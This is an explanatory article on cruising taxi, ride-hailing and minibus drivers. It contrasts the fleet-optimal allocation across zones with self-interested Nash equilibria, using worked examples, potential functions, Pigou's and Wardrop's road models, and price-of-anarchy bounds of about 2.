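# Cooperative and self-interested drivers: how a fleet's best cruising policy differs from each driver's best response

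## What does it mean for cruising drivers to be cooperative or rational?

Cruising is driving in search of a passenger or a parking place. Taxi drivers cruise between fares, and private motorists cruise at the end of a trip. How well a driver does depends on where the other drivers have gone, because a street full of passengers is a poor place to look if too many other empty taxis are there. Anyone modelling or advising these drivers has to decide what each of them is trying to achieve. One approach treats all the drivers as a single fleet and looks for the plan with the best total result. Another assumes that each driver wants the best personal result. Agussurja and Lau (2012), in *Toward Large-Scale Agent Guidance in an Urban Taxi Service*, worked out both for taxis in Singapore. They called drivers "fully cooperative" if they follow the fleet's plan even when another choice would suit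 them better, and "rational" if they maximise their own time with a passenger on board.

### Zones and crowding

The usual model of cruising divides a city into zones. Passengers turn up, or parking places come free, in each zone at a rate that does not depend on how many drivers are looking. Drivers may know from experience which zones are busy, but they cannot see where the other empty cars are. In Agussurja and Lau's model, if μ passengers a minute appear in a zone where n taxis are cruising, and there are more taxis than passengers, each taxi has a chance of μ/n of finding a fare in that minute. Doubling the number of taxis halves each driver's chance but does not change the number of trips the zone produces.

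Crowding is the fall in each driver's chance of success as more drivers search the same place. Road congestion occurs when extra vehicles slow the traffic for everyone on the road, including people who aren't searching. A long line of empty taxis outside a railway station at midnight is crowding without road congestion. Game theorists use the term "congestion game" for any game in which the reward from a resource depends only on how many players use it, so the resource can be a zone full of passengers as well as a road. Jalota and Tsao (2026), in *Informal and Privatized Transit*, use a congestion game to model minibus drivers choosing among fixed routes. In their main model, drivers compete only for riders, and travel times stay the same however many minibuses work a route.

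Crowded parking and traffic congestion occur together on a busy shopping street, so it takes some work to separate their effects. In *The external cruising costs of parking*, İnci, Van Ommeren and Kobus (2017) did this for a commercial street in Istanbul by measuring how much the inflow of cars into a parking location fell as the location filled up. One more car parked for an hour caused 3.6 other cars to cruise. The cost to those drivers was of the same order of magnitude as the cost of the traffic congestion from the parked car's trip, so a model that includes only traffic delay would omit a large cost.

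### Two taxis and two zones

A minimal example has two taxis and two zones. Zone A yields 12 fares an hour and zone B yields 5, whether one or both taxis are there. Every fare is worth the same, and two taxis in the same zone split its fares equally. The numbers are chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, and 12 fares an hour is unrealistically high for one taxi. The table gives the hourly fares of the first taxi, then the second.

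| | Second taxi in A | Second taxi in B |
|---|---|---|
| First taxi in A | 6 and 6, total 12 | 12 and 5, total 17 |
| First taxi in B | 5 and 12, total 17 | 2.5 and 2.5, total 5 |

A policy is a rule that gives a driver's action in every situation the driver may meet. In a full model, such as Agussurja and Lau's, a policy takes the position of every taxi and the number of minutes left, and returns a probability for each available move. With two taxis and a single hour, a policy is just a choice of zone.

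A driver's best response is the choice that gives that driver the most when the other drivers' choices are held fixed. If the other taxi is in A, going to A brings 6 and going to B brings 5. If the other taxi is in B, going to A brings 12 and going to B brings 2.5. A is the best response in both cases, so both drivers go to A, for a total of 12, and neither has a reason to move. A set of choices in which every driver is playing a best response is a Nash equilibrium, and this game has only one.

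The system optimum is the set of choices that gives all drivers together the highest total, regardless of who gains or loses. Here it is one taxi in each zone, for a total of 17. Neither driver at the equilibrium has made a mistake or lacks information. A driver who leaves A for B loses one fare an hour while the other driver gains six, but a self-interested driver considers only their own loss. According to *Drivers learn city-scale dynamic equilibrium* (2020), which uses pickup records from Manhattan, self-interested taxi drivers across a city also do not in general reach the highest total income for their industry, and a central planner who directed their search might.

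*Worst-case equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed measuring the loss from self-interest by comparing the worst Nash equilibrium with the system optimum, a measure known as the price of anarchy. The ratio of optimum to equilibrium is 1 when self-interest causes no loss. For the two taxis it is 17/12, or about 1.42, so the drivers collect about 71% of the fares they could have collected.

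"Worst" matters more when there are several equilibria or a whole family of games, and Jalota and Tsao take the worst case over both. Varying the yield of zone B in the taxi example gives a small family. While B yields less than 6, both taxis stay in A, and the ratio rises with B's yield, up to 1.5 when B yields exactly 6. When B yields between 6 and 24, one driver goes to each zone without being told to, and there is no loss. Above 24, both drivers go to B and there is a loss again, but the ratio stays below 1.5. The proportional loss from self-interest is therefore largest when the neglected zone is almost good enough to attract a driver.

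### Obedience, self-interest and coordination

These models assume that cooperative drivers follow a common objective and rational drivers follow their own interests. A cooperative driver whom the plan sends to B stays there for 5 fares even though 6 are available in A. The city and passengers are the same in both cases. Agussurja and Lau turn the rational model into the cooperative one by replacing the drivers' separate rewards with their sum and letting a central operator choose everyone's moves. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Driver Vehicle Dispatching and Repositioning Problem* (2019) describes the same switch in a simulated ride-hailing service, where one neural-network design learns either from each driver's own revenue or from the combined revenue of all drivers.

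A cooperative driver may be an employee who goes where the screen directs, or a driverless car, and a rational driver may be a generous person, so neither word describes a driver's character or intelligence. *Introduction to Noncooperative Game Theory* (2012), a textbook chapter, notes that self-interested agents need not want to harm each other, or even care only about themselves. In the taxi example, a driver who valued a colleague's fare at a fifth of one of their own would go to B whenever the colleague was in A, because losing one fare would matter less to them than a fifth of the six the colleague gained. The cruising models exclude such sympathy by defining the reward as the driver's own fares or occupied time. The same chapter explains that "cooperative" game theory takes the group as its basic unit and "noncooperative" game theory takes the individual, and that neither label settles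 whether the players' interests conflict.

The cooperative model also assumes that someone coordinates the drivers. Suppose both taxi drivers care only about their total fares but cannot see each other, talk or agree in advance who goes where. Each wants to be in the zone the other has not chosen, and the best they can do is to each go to A with the same probability p. The expected total is then 5 + 24p − 17p², which peaks at about 13.5 when p is 12/17, or about 0.71. This is about 1.5 fares more than the selfish pair collects, out of a possible gain of 5. To get the rest, a central operator has to tell the drivers apart and send one to each zone. A fleet can therefore fall short of its optimum because its drivers are selfish or because nobody coordinates them, and a result for "cooperative drivers" normally assumes that both problems are solved.

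Whether it is reasonable to assume that drivers will obey a central planner depends largely on who owns the cars. Pilot and Siddig (2025), in *Sequential Decision-making for Ride-hailing Fleet Control*, distinguish driverless services such as Waymo and Zoox, services with employed drivers such as Moia and Via, and services that rely on independent contractors, such as Uber and Lyft. They restrict their own model of central control to fleets that the provider owns. A planner has some control over contractors because an app matches them with passengers, but according to *Drivers learn city-scale dynamic equilibrium*, they still choose where to search and can accept or cancel trips to suit themselves. Mariani, Cabri and Zambonelli (2020), in *Coordination of Autonomous Vehicles*, similarly class the search for parking as competitive when the cars are private and collaborative when they belong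 to one fleet.

### Twelve for one driver, five for the other

In the example, the system optimum yields five more fares an hour in total than the equilibrium. The driver in A earns 12 and the driver in B earns 5, whereas each would earn 6 at the equilibrium. Because the driver in B is worse off, there is no reason to expect that driver to volunteer.

The drivers can fix this with payments. If the driver in A pays the other between 1 and 6 fares' worth of income each hour, neither does worse than at the equilibrium, and a payment of 3.5 leaves both with 8.5. Without payments, they can swap zones every hour and average the same 8.5. But a driver who stays in A while the other keeps alternating earns 12 and then 6, for a total of 18 over two hours instead of 17, while the other earns 11. So turn-taking lasts only if each driver knows that the other would stop alternating if cheated.

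Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues studied this choice in a laboratory in *How individuals learn to take turns*. Two players chose repeatedly between a freeway and a side road. They earned points, with the outcomes ranked in the same order as for the taxis: alone on the good road, together on the good road, alone on the bad road, and together on the bad road. Taking turns can beat the equilibrium in such a game when the two payoffs from using different roads add up to more than twice the equilibrium payoff. The taxis meet that condition, since 12 + 5 is more than 6 + 6. Most pairs began with both players on the freeway, but over 300 rounds, 17 of the 24 pairs learned to alternate and reached the system optimum.

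This result is encouraging for two people at computer terminals, but it is limited evidence about a city with thousands of taxi drivers who cannot identify one another. The experimenters had told the players that varying their decisions could earn everyone an average of 100 points a round, and this hint made them switch roads more often. Groups of four newcomers took longer than pairs to find the pattern, and the authors expect the time to grow further with the number of players.

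### The total that the optimum maximises

The best cruising policy depends on the objective, and studies use different ones. Agussurja and Lau maximise occupied time. Jalota and Tsao calculate drivers' total profit and the number of riders served separately, and the worst-case loss from self-interest differs between the two. Pilot and Siddig, who survey models of centrally controlled fleets, list several quantities used in objectives: fares, the costs of driving and charging, passengers' waiting time, the number of requests served, and unfairness to customers who live far from the centre. In *Hypernetwork-based approach for optimal composition design in partially controlled multi-agent systems* (2025), a platform pays some taxi drivers to act on its behalf and judges the outcome by a weighted average of the share of requests served and the share of fare income left after paying them.

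In the two-taxi example, most of these measures agree because every fare is worth the same and the example leaves out passengers' waiting time. They can easily disagree when fares differ. Suppose A's 12 units of income come from four long trips worth 3 each, B's 5 units come from five short trips worth 1 each, and there is only one taxi. It should go to A if the aim is income and to B if the aim is trips.

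The equilibrium can even be the best outcome if the aim is fairness. Suppose a drivers' association wants the highest possible income for its worst-paid member. Over a single hour, with no payments between drivers, it should send both taxis to A, because the worst-paid driver then earns 6 instead of 5. This is also the equilibrium, so the ratio of optimum to equilibrium is 1. If the association can rotate its drivers over two hours, it is again best to have one taxi in each zone, because each driver then averages 8.5 an hour. The objective must therefore also specify the period over which earnings are added up.

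Passengers are the people these totals most easily leave out. In *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020), ride-hailing drivers decide whether to leave their app on or switch it off. When some switch it off, the pricing algorithm detects a shortage and raises fares for those who remain. If there are as many customers as drivers, the drivers earn the most as a group when some of them stay offline and only a fraction of the customers are served. The drivers could take turns going offline, cooperating with one another at the passengers' expense.

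## Why does the best zone for one driver differ from the best zone for the fleet?

In the two-taxi example, the second driver goes to zone A to earn 6 fares an hour instead of 5 in zone B. The fleet gains nothing from this choice because all 6 fares would otherwise have gone to the first driver, while the 5 in zone B would be new. In larger zones, an extra taxi usually picks up a few passengers whom nobody else would have reached and takes others from colleagues. For simplicity, we assume that every trip is worth the same and that the fleet aims to maximize its total number of trips.

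### Averages and marginals

Let m(s) be the number of pickups an hour in a zone where s taxis are cruising. If the taxis are alike, each can expect the zone's average of m(s)/s pickups an hour. Drivers compare these averages and move from zones with a low average to zones with a high one until every zone in use has the same average and no unused zone offers more. This is the Nash equilibrium in a fleet large enough that one taxi barely changes the average.

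A fleet manager instead compares how many pickups each zone would gain from one more taxi. With many taxis, this is close to the slope m′(s), the zone's marginal. If the marginal is higher in B than in A, moving a taxi from A to B raises total pickups, so at the system optimum every zone in use has the same marginal. This test is reliable as long as each extra taxi adds fewer pickups than the one before. *Drivers learn city-scale dynamic equilibrium* relies on pickup functions of this shape, which describe passengers who lose patience and stop hailing if no taxi comes.

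The two quantities are linked by a line of algebra. Write a(s) for the average, so that m(s) = s·a(s). The product rule then gives

m′(s) = a(s) + s·a′(s).

The term a(s) is what the newcomer earns. Crowding makes a′(s) negative, so each of the s drivers already in the zone loses a little when another arrives, and s·a′(s) is their combined loss. A driver who looks only at their own earnings ignores s·a′(s).

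### Forty taxis

Suppose s taxis in a zone pick up m(s) = Ds/(s + 10) passengers an hour, where D is the number of passengers an hour who want a taxi there. Ten taxis pick up half of them and 30 pick up three quarters, but no number of taxis picks up all of them. Suppose also that D is 90 in zone A and 40 in zone B, and that 40 taxis divide themselves between the two zones.

A zone with s taxis averages D/(s + 10) trips per taxi per hour. With 40 taxis in all, the averages in A, 90/(s + 10), and B, 40/(s + 10), are equal when about 31.5 taxis are in A and 8.5 are in B. Half a taxi can represent one that splits its hour between the zones. Each taxi then makes 2.17 trips an hour, and the fleet makes 86.7.

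Adding one more taxi to a zone adds about 10D/(s + 10)² trips an hour to the fleet's total. The total is highest when this gain is the same in both zones, which makes s + 10 proportional to the square root of D, a ratio of 3 to 2 here. That puts 26 taxis in A and 14 in B, and the fleet makes 88.3 trips an hour. When drivers choose zones in their own interest, the fleet makes about 1.7 fewer trips an hour, a loss of 2%.

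| | A at equilibrium | B at equilibrium | A at optimum | B at optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxis | 31.5 | 8.5 | 26 | 14 |
| Trips an hour in the zone | 68.3 | 18.3 | 65.0 | 23.3 |
| Average: trips per taxi | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.50 | 1.67 |
| Marginal: trips one more taxi adds | 0.52 | 1.17 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

At the fleet's optimum, a taxi in A makes 2.5 trips an hour and a taxi in B makes 1.67, so drivers in B have a reason to move to A. If one does, A has 27 taxis, the average there falls to 2.43, and the driver who moved gains 0.77 trips an hour. The 26 drivers already in A lose 0.07 each, or 1.76 in total, and the 13 drivers still in B gain 0.94 in total because they have one less competitor. The fleet as a whole loses 0.05 trips an hour, which is too little to notice.

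The fleet's total changes little near the optimum, so the loss stays small even after five or six drivers have moved. This also makes the optimum hard to maintain, because drivers gain little by cooperating. If the 40 drivers pooled their fares and followed the plan, each would average 2.21 trips an hour instead of 2.17, or one extra trip for every 24 hours of work. But a driver who leaves the plan and goes to A immediately gains 0.77 trips an hour. A charge equivalent to 0.83 trips an hour for working in A would remove the incentive to go there.

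The 2% loss is specific to these numbers. Other pickup functions can lead to much larger losses, up to limits that theorists have worked out for families of models.

### Pigou's carts and Wardrop's routes

Economists worked out the distinction between average and marginal for roads long before anyone applied it to cruising. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, reprints the original passage from the first edition of Arthur Pigou's *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). In Pigou's example, two roads join the same two places, and carts left to themselves spread out until the "trouble" of driving is equal on both. Pigou pointed out that moving a few carts to the other road might greatly ease the journey for those who stayed while adding only slightly to the trouble on the other road, so a well-chosen tax on the first road could improve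 on the natural outcome.

Pigou used the example of the roads to argue that any competitive industry with diminishing returns produces too much. Allyn Young and Frank Knight argued, correctly, that this general claim was wrong. Pigou dropped the example from later editions. Knight's 1924 reply explained it more clearly than Pigou had, using trucks instead of carts and two cost curves for the better road. One curve showed the average cost of a trip, which is the cost each trucker saw. The other showed how much an extra trip raised the total cost of all trips.

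Knight also showed that a private owner of the good road would charge truckers exactly the cost that each imposed on the others, so private ownership would end the overuse without a tax. The argument depends on a second road that never fills up, because the fixed cost of using that road limits what the owner can charge. It doesn't apply well to taxis, since nobody owns the passengers in a city district and the other districts are crowded too. According to McDonald, transport economists revived the two-road example in the 1950s. Beckmann, McGuire and Winsten then expressed the cost that one more driver imposes on the rest as the rise in the average driver's cost multiplied by the number of drivers. With earnings in place of costs, this is the term s·a′(s).

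Wardrop's *Some Theoretical Aspects of Road Traffic Research* (1952) gives two alternative criteria for dividing traffic among routes. Under the first, all the routes in use take the same time, and no unused route would be quicker. Under the second, the average journey time is as short as possible. Wardrop thought the first quite likely in practice, because traffic would settle where no driver could save time by switching routes. He called the second the most efficient, because it minimises the total time vehicles spend on the road.

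Route choice follows the same mathematics as the taxi rule. If a flow q takes time t on a route, drivers equalise t across routes, whereas the efficient division equalises the rate at which total travel time, q·t, rises with q. Wardrop worked through an invented case with three routes and judged the advantage of the efficient division "not very great". Like the example of the 40 taxis, this single case cannot show that the advantage is small in general.

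### The quantity that selfish drivers maximise

Self-interested drivers' choices maximise the game's potential function rather than total pickups, and knowing this function makes the equilibrium much easier to find. To calculate it, we add taxis to each zone one at a time and record the trips per hour that each can expect on arrival. In zone A, this is 90/11 for the first taxi, 90/12 for the second, and so on. We keep each figure unchanged even though later arrivals reduce the earlier taxis' trips. The potential function is the sum of the figures for both zones.

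When a driver moves from B to A, the sum gains a new last entry for A and loses the last entry for B. The potential therefore changes by exactly as much as that driver's own earnings. The driver who left the optimum above gained 0.77 trips an hour, so the potential rose by 0.77 while the fleet's total fell by 0.05. Every self-interested move raises the potential. Because 40 taxis can be arranged in only a finite number of ways, drivers who move one at a time must eventually reach an arrangement where none of them can earn more by switching zones. In this example, that arrangement has 32 taxis in A and 8 in B.

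If taxis can divide their time as finely as they like, the sums become integrals of the average, which are 90 ln((s + 10)/10) for A and 40 ln((s + 10)/10) for B. The potential is 152.7 at the equilibrium and 150.3 at the optimum, but total trips are 86.7 at the equilibrium and 88.3 at the optimum. The potential is higher at the equilibrium because it counts each taxi's earnings on arrival without subtracting what that taxi takes from the others.

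The argument for whole vehicles goes back to Rosenthal (1973), *The Network Equilibrium Problem in Integers*, which treats travellers choosing paths through a road network. This is a congestion game because the cost of each road depends only on how many travellers use it. For each road, Rosenthal added the cost with one user, the cost with two, and so on up to the actual number of users, then summed over all roads. Any choice of paths that makes this sum as low as possible is an equilibrium, because a traveller who could save by switching paths would lower the sum further. The proof works whether costs are positive or negative and whether they rise or fall with use, so it covers drivers who share a reward as well as drivers who delay each other. Rosenthal remarked that the solution does not in general minimise total travel time.

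Treating vehicles as divisible can give a badly wrong answer when there are few of them. In Rosenthal's example, six travellers go from one place to six different destinations. Each can take a private direct road, which costs 40 times the square of the traffic on it, or an indirect route over a shared road, which costs 7 plus the shared road's traffic. If travellers could split themselves, they would send half of themselves along each route, at a cost of 10 either way, and the shared road would carry a flow of 3. Since they can't, all six take the shared road, which costs each of them 13 instead of 40, and its flow is 6, twice the approximation. In the taxi example, the same approximation is off by only half a taxi because dozens of taxis share each zone.

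Rosenthal's guarantee also depends on each player controlling a single vehicle. The paper gives central taxi dispatching as a case where this condition fails. It constructs a small game in which one player has a single vehicle and the other sends out two, minimising the pair's combined cost. Whatever the players choose, one of them wants to change, so the game has no equilibrium unless they randomise.

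The outcome is more orderly if the companies are of equal size and can divide their capacity freely. Zhang and Ghanem (2020), in *Multi-market Oligopoly of Equal Capacity*, analysed that case for n firms that each earn a share of a market's revenue in proportion to what they put into it. At equilibrium, a firm's gain from putting slightly more into a market is, before costs,

(1 − 1/n) × average + (1/n) × marginal.

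A firm with 1/n of the taxis bears 1/n of the crowding it causes, and takes only that share into account. A single firm bears all of it and so chooses the optimum. In the 40-taxi example, two companies with 20 taxis each would together send 29.3 to A and 10.7 to B and make 87.8 trips an hour, recovering about two thirds of the loss. Each of 40 independent drivers bears only 1/40 of the crowding they cause, so the result is almost the same as if they ignored it. Zhang and Ghanem also proved that firms which keep shifting their effort towards whatever pays them more will approach this equilibrium from any starting point, provided that costs have a simple quadratic form. Drivers who learn from experience in this way reach the equilibrium and stay there, even when the optimum would pay more in total.

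### When the two allocations agree

A newcomer takes some pickups from colleagues in nearly any zone. This alone doesn't put taxis in the wrong zones, because the number of taxis is fixed and each has to go somewhere. Taxis end up in the wrong zones when newcomers take a larger share of their earnings from colleagues in one zone than in another. In the 40-taxi example, this share is s/(s + 10) in a zone with s taxis. At the equilibrium it is 76% in A and 46% in B, so the fleet would gain by moving taxis from A to B. If the share is the same in every zone in use, equal average earnings imply equal marginal earnings, and self-interest divides the taxis correctly between those zones.

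Identical zones meet this condition, since the taxis spread evenly under either rule, and so do zones that differ only in scale. The example gives both zones a constant of 10, meaning that ten taxis cover half the demand in either, although A has more than twice the demand. If A's constant were 22.5, in proportion to its 90 passengers, A would be a larger copy of B, and the drivers would split 27.7 to 12.3 whether they followed their own interest or the fleet's. How much the fleet loses to self-interest therefore depends on whether a busy zone is bigger or denser, and a passenger count alone is not enough to tell which.

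Pickup functions that are power laws with a common exponent also meet the condition. If m(s) = c·s^β, the marginal is β times the average, whatever c is. With β = ½, pickups of 12√s in A and 6√s in B put 32 of the 40 taxis in A and 8 in B under both rules. If the exponents differ between zones, the two rules give different allocations. A power law with a positive exponent can hold only over a limited range, because pickups cannot keep growing once every passenger has a taxi.

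The loss also disappears when the fleet is large enough, but for a different reason. The next table shows this by varying the number of taxis in the same two zones.

| Taxis | Equilibrium (A, B) | Trips an hour | Optimum (A, B) | Trips an hour | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5, 0 | 30.0 | 5, 0 | 30.0 | none |
| 12 | 12, 0 | 49.1 | 9.2, 2.8 | 51.9 | 5.4% |
| 40 | 31.5, 8.5 | 86.7 | 26, 14 | 88.3 | 1.9% |
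| 400 | 281, 119 | 123.8 | 242, 158 | 124.0 | 0.2% |

With 400 taxis, the two rules still send 39 of them to different places, but the difference hardly matters because nearly all of the 130 passengers get a taxi either way. This outcome is efficient only in terms of trips served. Each taxi makes 0.3 trips an hour, so a city that counted fuel or drivers' time would want fewer taxis.

### Thin zones that nobody serves

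The loss in the table is largest at around 12 taxis, when self-interested drivers leave B empty. The first driver to enter B would get at most 4 trips an hour, compared with 4.1 in A, so nobody goes. The fleet's best policy would put nearly three taxis there.

Wardrop's criteria for route choice explain the difference. Drivers start using a route only when its empty-road travel time is shorter than the time they already spend on other routes. The efficient division uses the route once its empty-road time is shorter than the marginal time on the others, which is the total travel time one more driver would add. Similarly, taxi drivers enter a zone only when its first taxi would earn more than the common average per taxi in the zones already served. It is best for the fleet to serve the zone once its first taxi would earn more than the common marginal return, which is lower. Drivers therefore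 leave zones between the two thresholds unserved, although the fleet would gain from serving them.

With 40 taxis, a third zone with the same constant of 10 attracts self-interested drivers only if it has more than about 21.7 passengers an hour, but the fleet should serve it from about 6.9. If it has 20, no driver goes there at equilibrium, and the fleet still makes 86.7 trips an hour. The best plan sends 5.4 taxis there, which pick up 7 of the 20 passengers, and the total rises to 91.2. The loss from self-interest rises from 2% to 5%, and passengers in the third zone bear much of it because they have no taxis. Jalota and Tsao describe a similar pattern in minibuses and other informal transport, where operators crowd onto profitable corridors and leave neighbourhoods at the edge of the city underserved.

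Queues can keep drivers out of a thin zone for even longer. *Closed Non-atomic Resource Allocation Games* (Courcoubetis and Dimakis, 2020) models three regions in a row. One customer per unit of time appears at each end, and all of them want to go to the middle. A ride from region 1 pays 2 and a ride from region 3 pays 1. Every leg takes one unit of time, and drivers return empty to fetch the next customer.

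Two units of drivers are enough to carry everyone from region 1. Beyond that, an extra driver joins a queue and adds no rides, so the marginal reward is zero, but drivers still join because the average reward is higher than in region 3. At four units, the wait in region 1 is long enough to make the regions equally attractive. The drivers then earn 2 per unit of time in total, but would earn 3 if half of them went to region 3. Between four and six units, each additional driver goes to region 3. From six units onwards, the drivers serve both regions fully and the loss disappears. This model also has a potential function. It is built from the logarithm of total reward, and the drivers "unknowingly maximize" it, in the paper's words.

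### Moves that determine the next hour

So far a driver has chosen a zone for a single hour. But each trip also determines where the taxi ends up, and a good fare can end in a place with no passengers for the return journey. Courcoubetis and Dimakis model this by fixing the proportion of customers in each region who travel to each of the others and requiring as many drivers to enter a region as leave it. A driver then judges a fare by the reward per unit of time over the whole circuit, including any empty leg back.

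Even a driver who correctly counts the empty leg may choose a zone that isn't best for the fleet. The driver values the taxi's location next hour by the average earnings there, while the fleet values it by the marginal earnings, meaning the amount one more taxi there adds to the fleet's total. The conditions for agreement must therefore hold in the zones drivers reach later as well as in the ones where they start.

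Adding an hour to the two-taxi example shows this. In a quiet early hour, the drivers can wait at a station next to zone A or at a hospital next to zone B. Each place yields one fare in total, however many taxis wait there. In the following hour, each driver works in the zone next to where they waited, with 12 fares in A and 5 in B as before. If only the early hour counted, the station and the hospital would be equally good and each driver would prefer to wait where the other isn't, so one would go to each and the fleet would lose nothing.

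This changes if the drivers look ahead. When the other driver is at the station, a driver who also waits there earns half a fare now and 6 later, for a total of 6.5. Going to the hospital earns 1 now and 5 later, for a total of 6. When the other driver is at the hospital, the station's advantage is even larger. Both drivers therefore choose the station and earn 13 between them. The two short-sighted drivers would have earned 19, because splitting up in the early hour also leaves one driver in each zone for the busy hour. In this case, giving self-interested drivers better foresight makes the fleet worse off.

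## How much can self-interest cost in the worst case?

The 40 taxis lost 2% of their trips to self-interest, and the pair of taxis lost 29% of their fares. These losses depend on the demand in each zone. The price of anarchy is the worst-case ratio, over all possible zones, of what a planner could obtain to what self-interested drivers collect. In most models of drivers looking for passengers it is 2, so the drivers still collect at least half of what a planner could. In some parking games the ratio has no upper limit.

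### One rich zone and many poor ones

The standard bad case has n taxis. One zone has n passengers, and n − 1 other zones have one passenger each. As before, taxis in the same zone split its passengers equally, and a taxi alone in a zone could carry all its passengers within the hour.

If every taxi goes to the rich zone, each carries one passenger. A driver who left for a poor zone would also carry one, so nobody gains by moving, and the taxis are at a Nash equilibrium that serves n people. A planner would keep one taxi in the rich zone and send the others to the poor zones, one to each. That serves everyone, 2n − 1 people in all, and the ratio of optimum to equilibrium is

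(2n − 1)/n = 2 − 1/n.

For two taxis this is 1.5, the same as the worst ratio in the two-taxi example. It is 1.9 for ten taxis and 1.99 for a hundred.

The result barely depends on drivers being indifferent between staying in the rich zone and leaving. If a trip from a poor zone pays 0.99 of a normal fare, every driver strictly prefers the rich zone whatever the others do, and the ratio hardly changes. The assumption about how many passengers one taxi can carry matters much more. If the limit is k passengers an hour, the planner has to keep n/k taxis in the rich zone, and the ratio drops to 2 − 1/k. At three trips an hour it is 1.67. At one trip an hour the loss disappears, since n taxis can then carry only n passengers an hour wherever they look. In this example, the loss therefore approaches half only if a few taxis could serve every passenger in the rich zone and the rest just share the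 fares.

### Why the loss stops at half

With this kind of sharing, taxis at any equilibrium collect at least half as much as they would under the planner's best plan, however the zones are arranged. The proof compares the equilibrium with that plan, which needs only one taxi in each zone it serves. At the equilibrium, some of these zones already have taxis, which collect everything there, so these zones together cannot be worth more than the equilibrium total.

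The rest of the plan's zones are empty at the equilibrium. The driver whom the plan sends to one of these zones could have gone there alone and kept all its fares, so they must already earn at least that much. Summed over drivers, the fares in the empty zones are therefore at most the equilibrium total. The plan's other zones are also worth at most that total, so the plan yields at most twice as much.

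In 2002 Adrian Vetta proved the same bound for a much wider class of games, in which an extra player never lowers the total but adds less to it than earlier players did, each player receives at least what they add, and the players together receive no more than the total. Cruising taxis meet these conditions whenever pickups show diminishing returns, because each driver earns the zone's average, which is never less than what that driver adds. Drivers therefore overrate crowded zones, but they never underrate an empty one, because the first driver to arrive keeps everything earned there.

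Market-sharing games have the same structure. Players choose which markets to serve and split each market's revenue with whoever else serves it. *Market sharing games applied to content distribution in ad hoc networks* (Goemans, Li and Thottan, 2006) applies these games to mobile phone networks in which some subscribers receive incentives to store popular data items for others. A popular item corresponds to the rich zone.

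The bound does not require drivers to settle at an equilibrium, because the argument only compares what each driver earns with what that driver would get in the zone the plan assigns them. If drivers keep switching zones, but over the months each earns at least as much as they would have by always going to any one zone, the drivers together still collect at least half of the optimum on average.

### Drivers who return to the pool

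Courcoubetis and Dimakis proved that the bound is also 2 for closed systems like their three-region example. In these systems, a constant number of drivers circulate indefinitely, queue where passengers are scarce, and maximise their long-run average earnings. The proof requires that all drivers have the same rewards and travel times, that no single driver is large enough to affect the others, and that driving always pays something, however long the queues.

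At equilibrium some drivers are queueing and the rest are active, either carrying a passenger or driving empty to another region. Courcoubetis and Dimakis showed that the active drivers earn exactly what a planner could get from a fleet of that size. Queueing therefore accounts for the whole loss. Let F(d) be the best total reward per unit of time from d drivers, and let a be the number who are active. The equilibrium total is F(a), and it satisfies F(a) = F′(a)·d, which means that the average over all drivers, including those in the queue, equals the marginal value of one more active driver. Because F has diminishing returns, putting the d − a queueing drivers to work adds at most F′(a)·(d − a). Dividing by F(a) gives

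optimum / equilibrium ≤ 1 + (d − a)/d.

The last term is the share of drivers in a queue. If a quarter of the fleet is queueing, the ratio is at most 1.25, and it can approach 2 only if nearly all drivers are queueing. In the three-region example with four units of drivers, half the drivers were queueing and the ratio was 1.5, exactly the limit.

The paper's extreme example resembles the rich zone. It has one unit of drivers and two kinds of round trip, each lasting one unit of time. The rich trip pays 10, but passengers for it arrive at a rate of only 0.1 per unit of time. The poor trip pays 1 and is always available. If everyone queues for the rich trip, each driver waits 9 units of time and drives for 1, earning an average of 1 per unit of time, the same as on the poor trip. The drivers' total is then also 1 per unit of time. A planner would put a tenth of them on the rich trip and the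 rest on the poor one, for a total of 1.9. If the rich trip pays 100 and its passengers arrive at a rate of 0.01, the planner's total is 1.99 times what the drivers earn when they all queue.

Courcoubetis and Dimakis also found a charge that removes the loss. Drivers pay for each passenger they pick up, and the price equals what one more such passenger would add to the best total. In the example, the driver pays 9 for a rich trip, so both kinds of trip leave the driver with 1. Nobody then has a reason to queue, and the total rises to 1.9. Whoever collects the charge gets 0.9 of that, and the drivers keep 1, the same as before. In general, drivers never keep more after the charges than they earned without them, so they would have good reason to oppose the scheme unless they got the money back.

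The limit of 2 no longer holds when drivers earn different amounts per trip. Suppose one passenger appears per unit of time, one driver earns 100 per trip, and 100 other drivers earn 1. If they all join the same queue, the high-earning driver gets about one trip in 101, and the group earns about 2 per trip. A planner who reserved every trip for that driver would collect 100, about 50 times as much. Increasing both the difference in earnings and the number of ordinary drivers can make this ratio arbitrarily large. But the planner's solution leaves 100 drivers without work, and it is the best outcome only for someone who cares about total income and not about who earns it.

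Impatience can have a similar effect. Li, Dimakis and Courcoubetis (2025), in *On the Effect of Time Preferences on the Price of Anarchy*, studied drivers who value money less the later it arrives. If its value falls at a constant rate β, the worst-case ratio is 1 + M, where

M = (e^(βτ) − 1)/(βτ)

and τ is the longest time that a job can take, including the wait. With no impatience M is 1, which gives the usual 2. If money loses about 10% of its value over the longest job, the limit rises only to 2.05. It is 2.7 when βτ is 1 and 7.4 when βτ is 3, and it has no maximum, because very impatient drivers take small quick jobs and ignore long ones that pay far more per hour. Taxi drivers hardly discount their income within a shift, so this matters little for them. The bound also returns to 2 if impatience fades with distance, as it does when people care a lot about today versus tomorrow but little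 about day 100 versus day 101, provided that a steady equilibrium exists at all.

### Minibuses and their riders

In Jalota and Tsao's model of informal transit, each minibus driver keeps to one route for the whole peak period, fills the minibus with riders at one end, drives to the other and returns empty. Riders choose between the minibus and an alternative such as walking, based on the fare, the queue and the inconvenience of arriving early or late. From this behaviour, Jalota and Tsao derived that extra minibuses attract riders to a route, but with diminishing returns, so profit per driver falls as more drivers join, which is assumed rather than derived in other models.

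This is enough to prove that the selfish drivers' combined profit is never less than half of the optimum. On routes with at least as many drivers in equilibrium as in the optimal plan, the plan earns no more than the selfish drivers do. On all other routes, the plan uses more drivers, so each earns at most the common equilibrium profit, and together they earn at most the equilibrium total. The bound holds even if extra minibuses slow the traffic.

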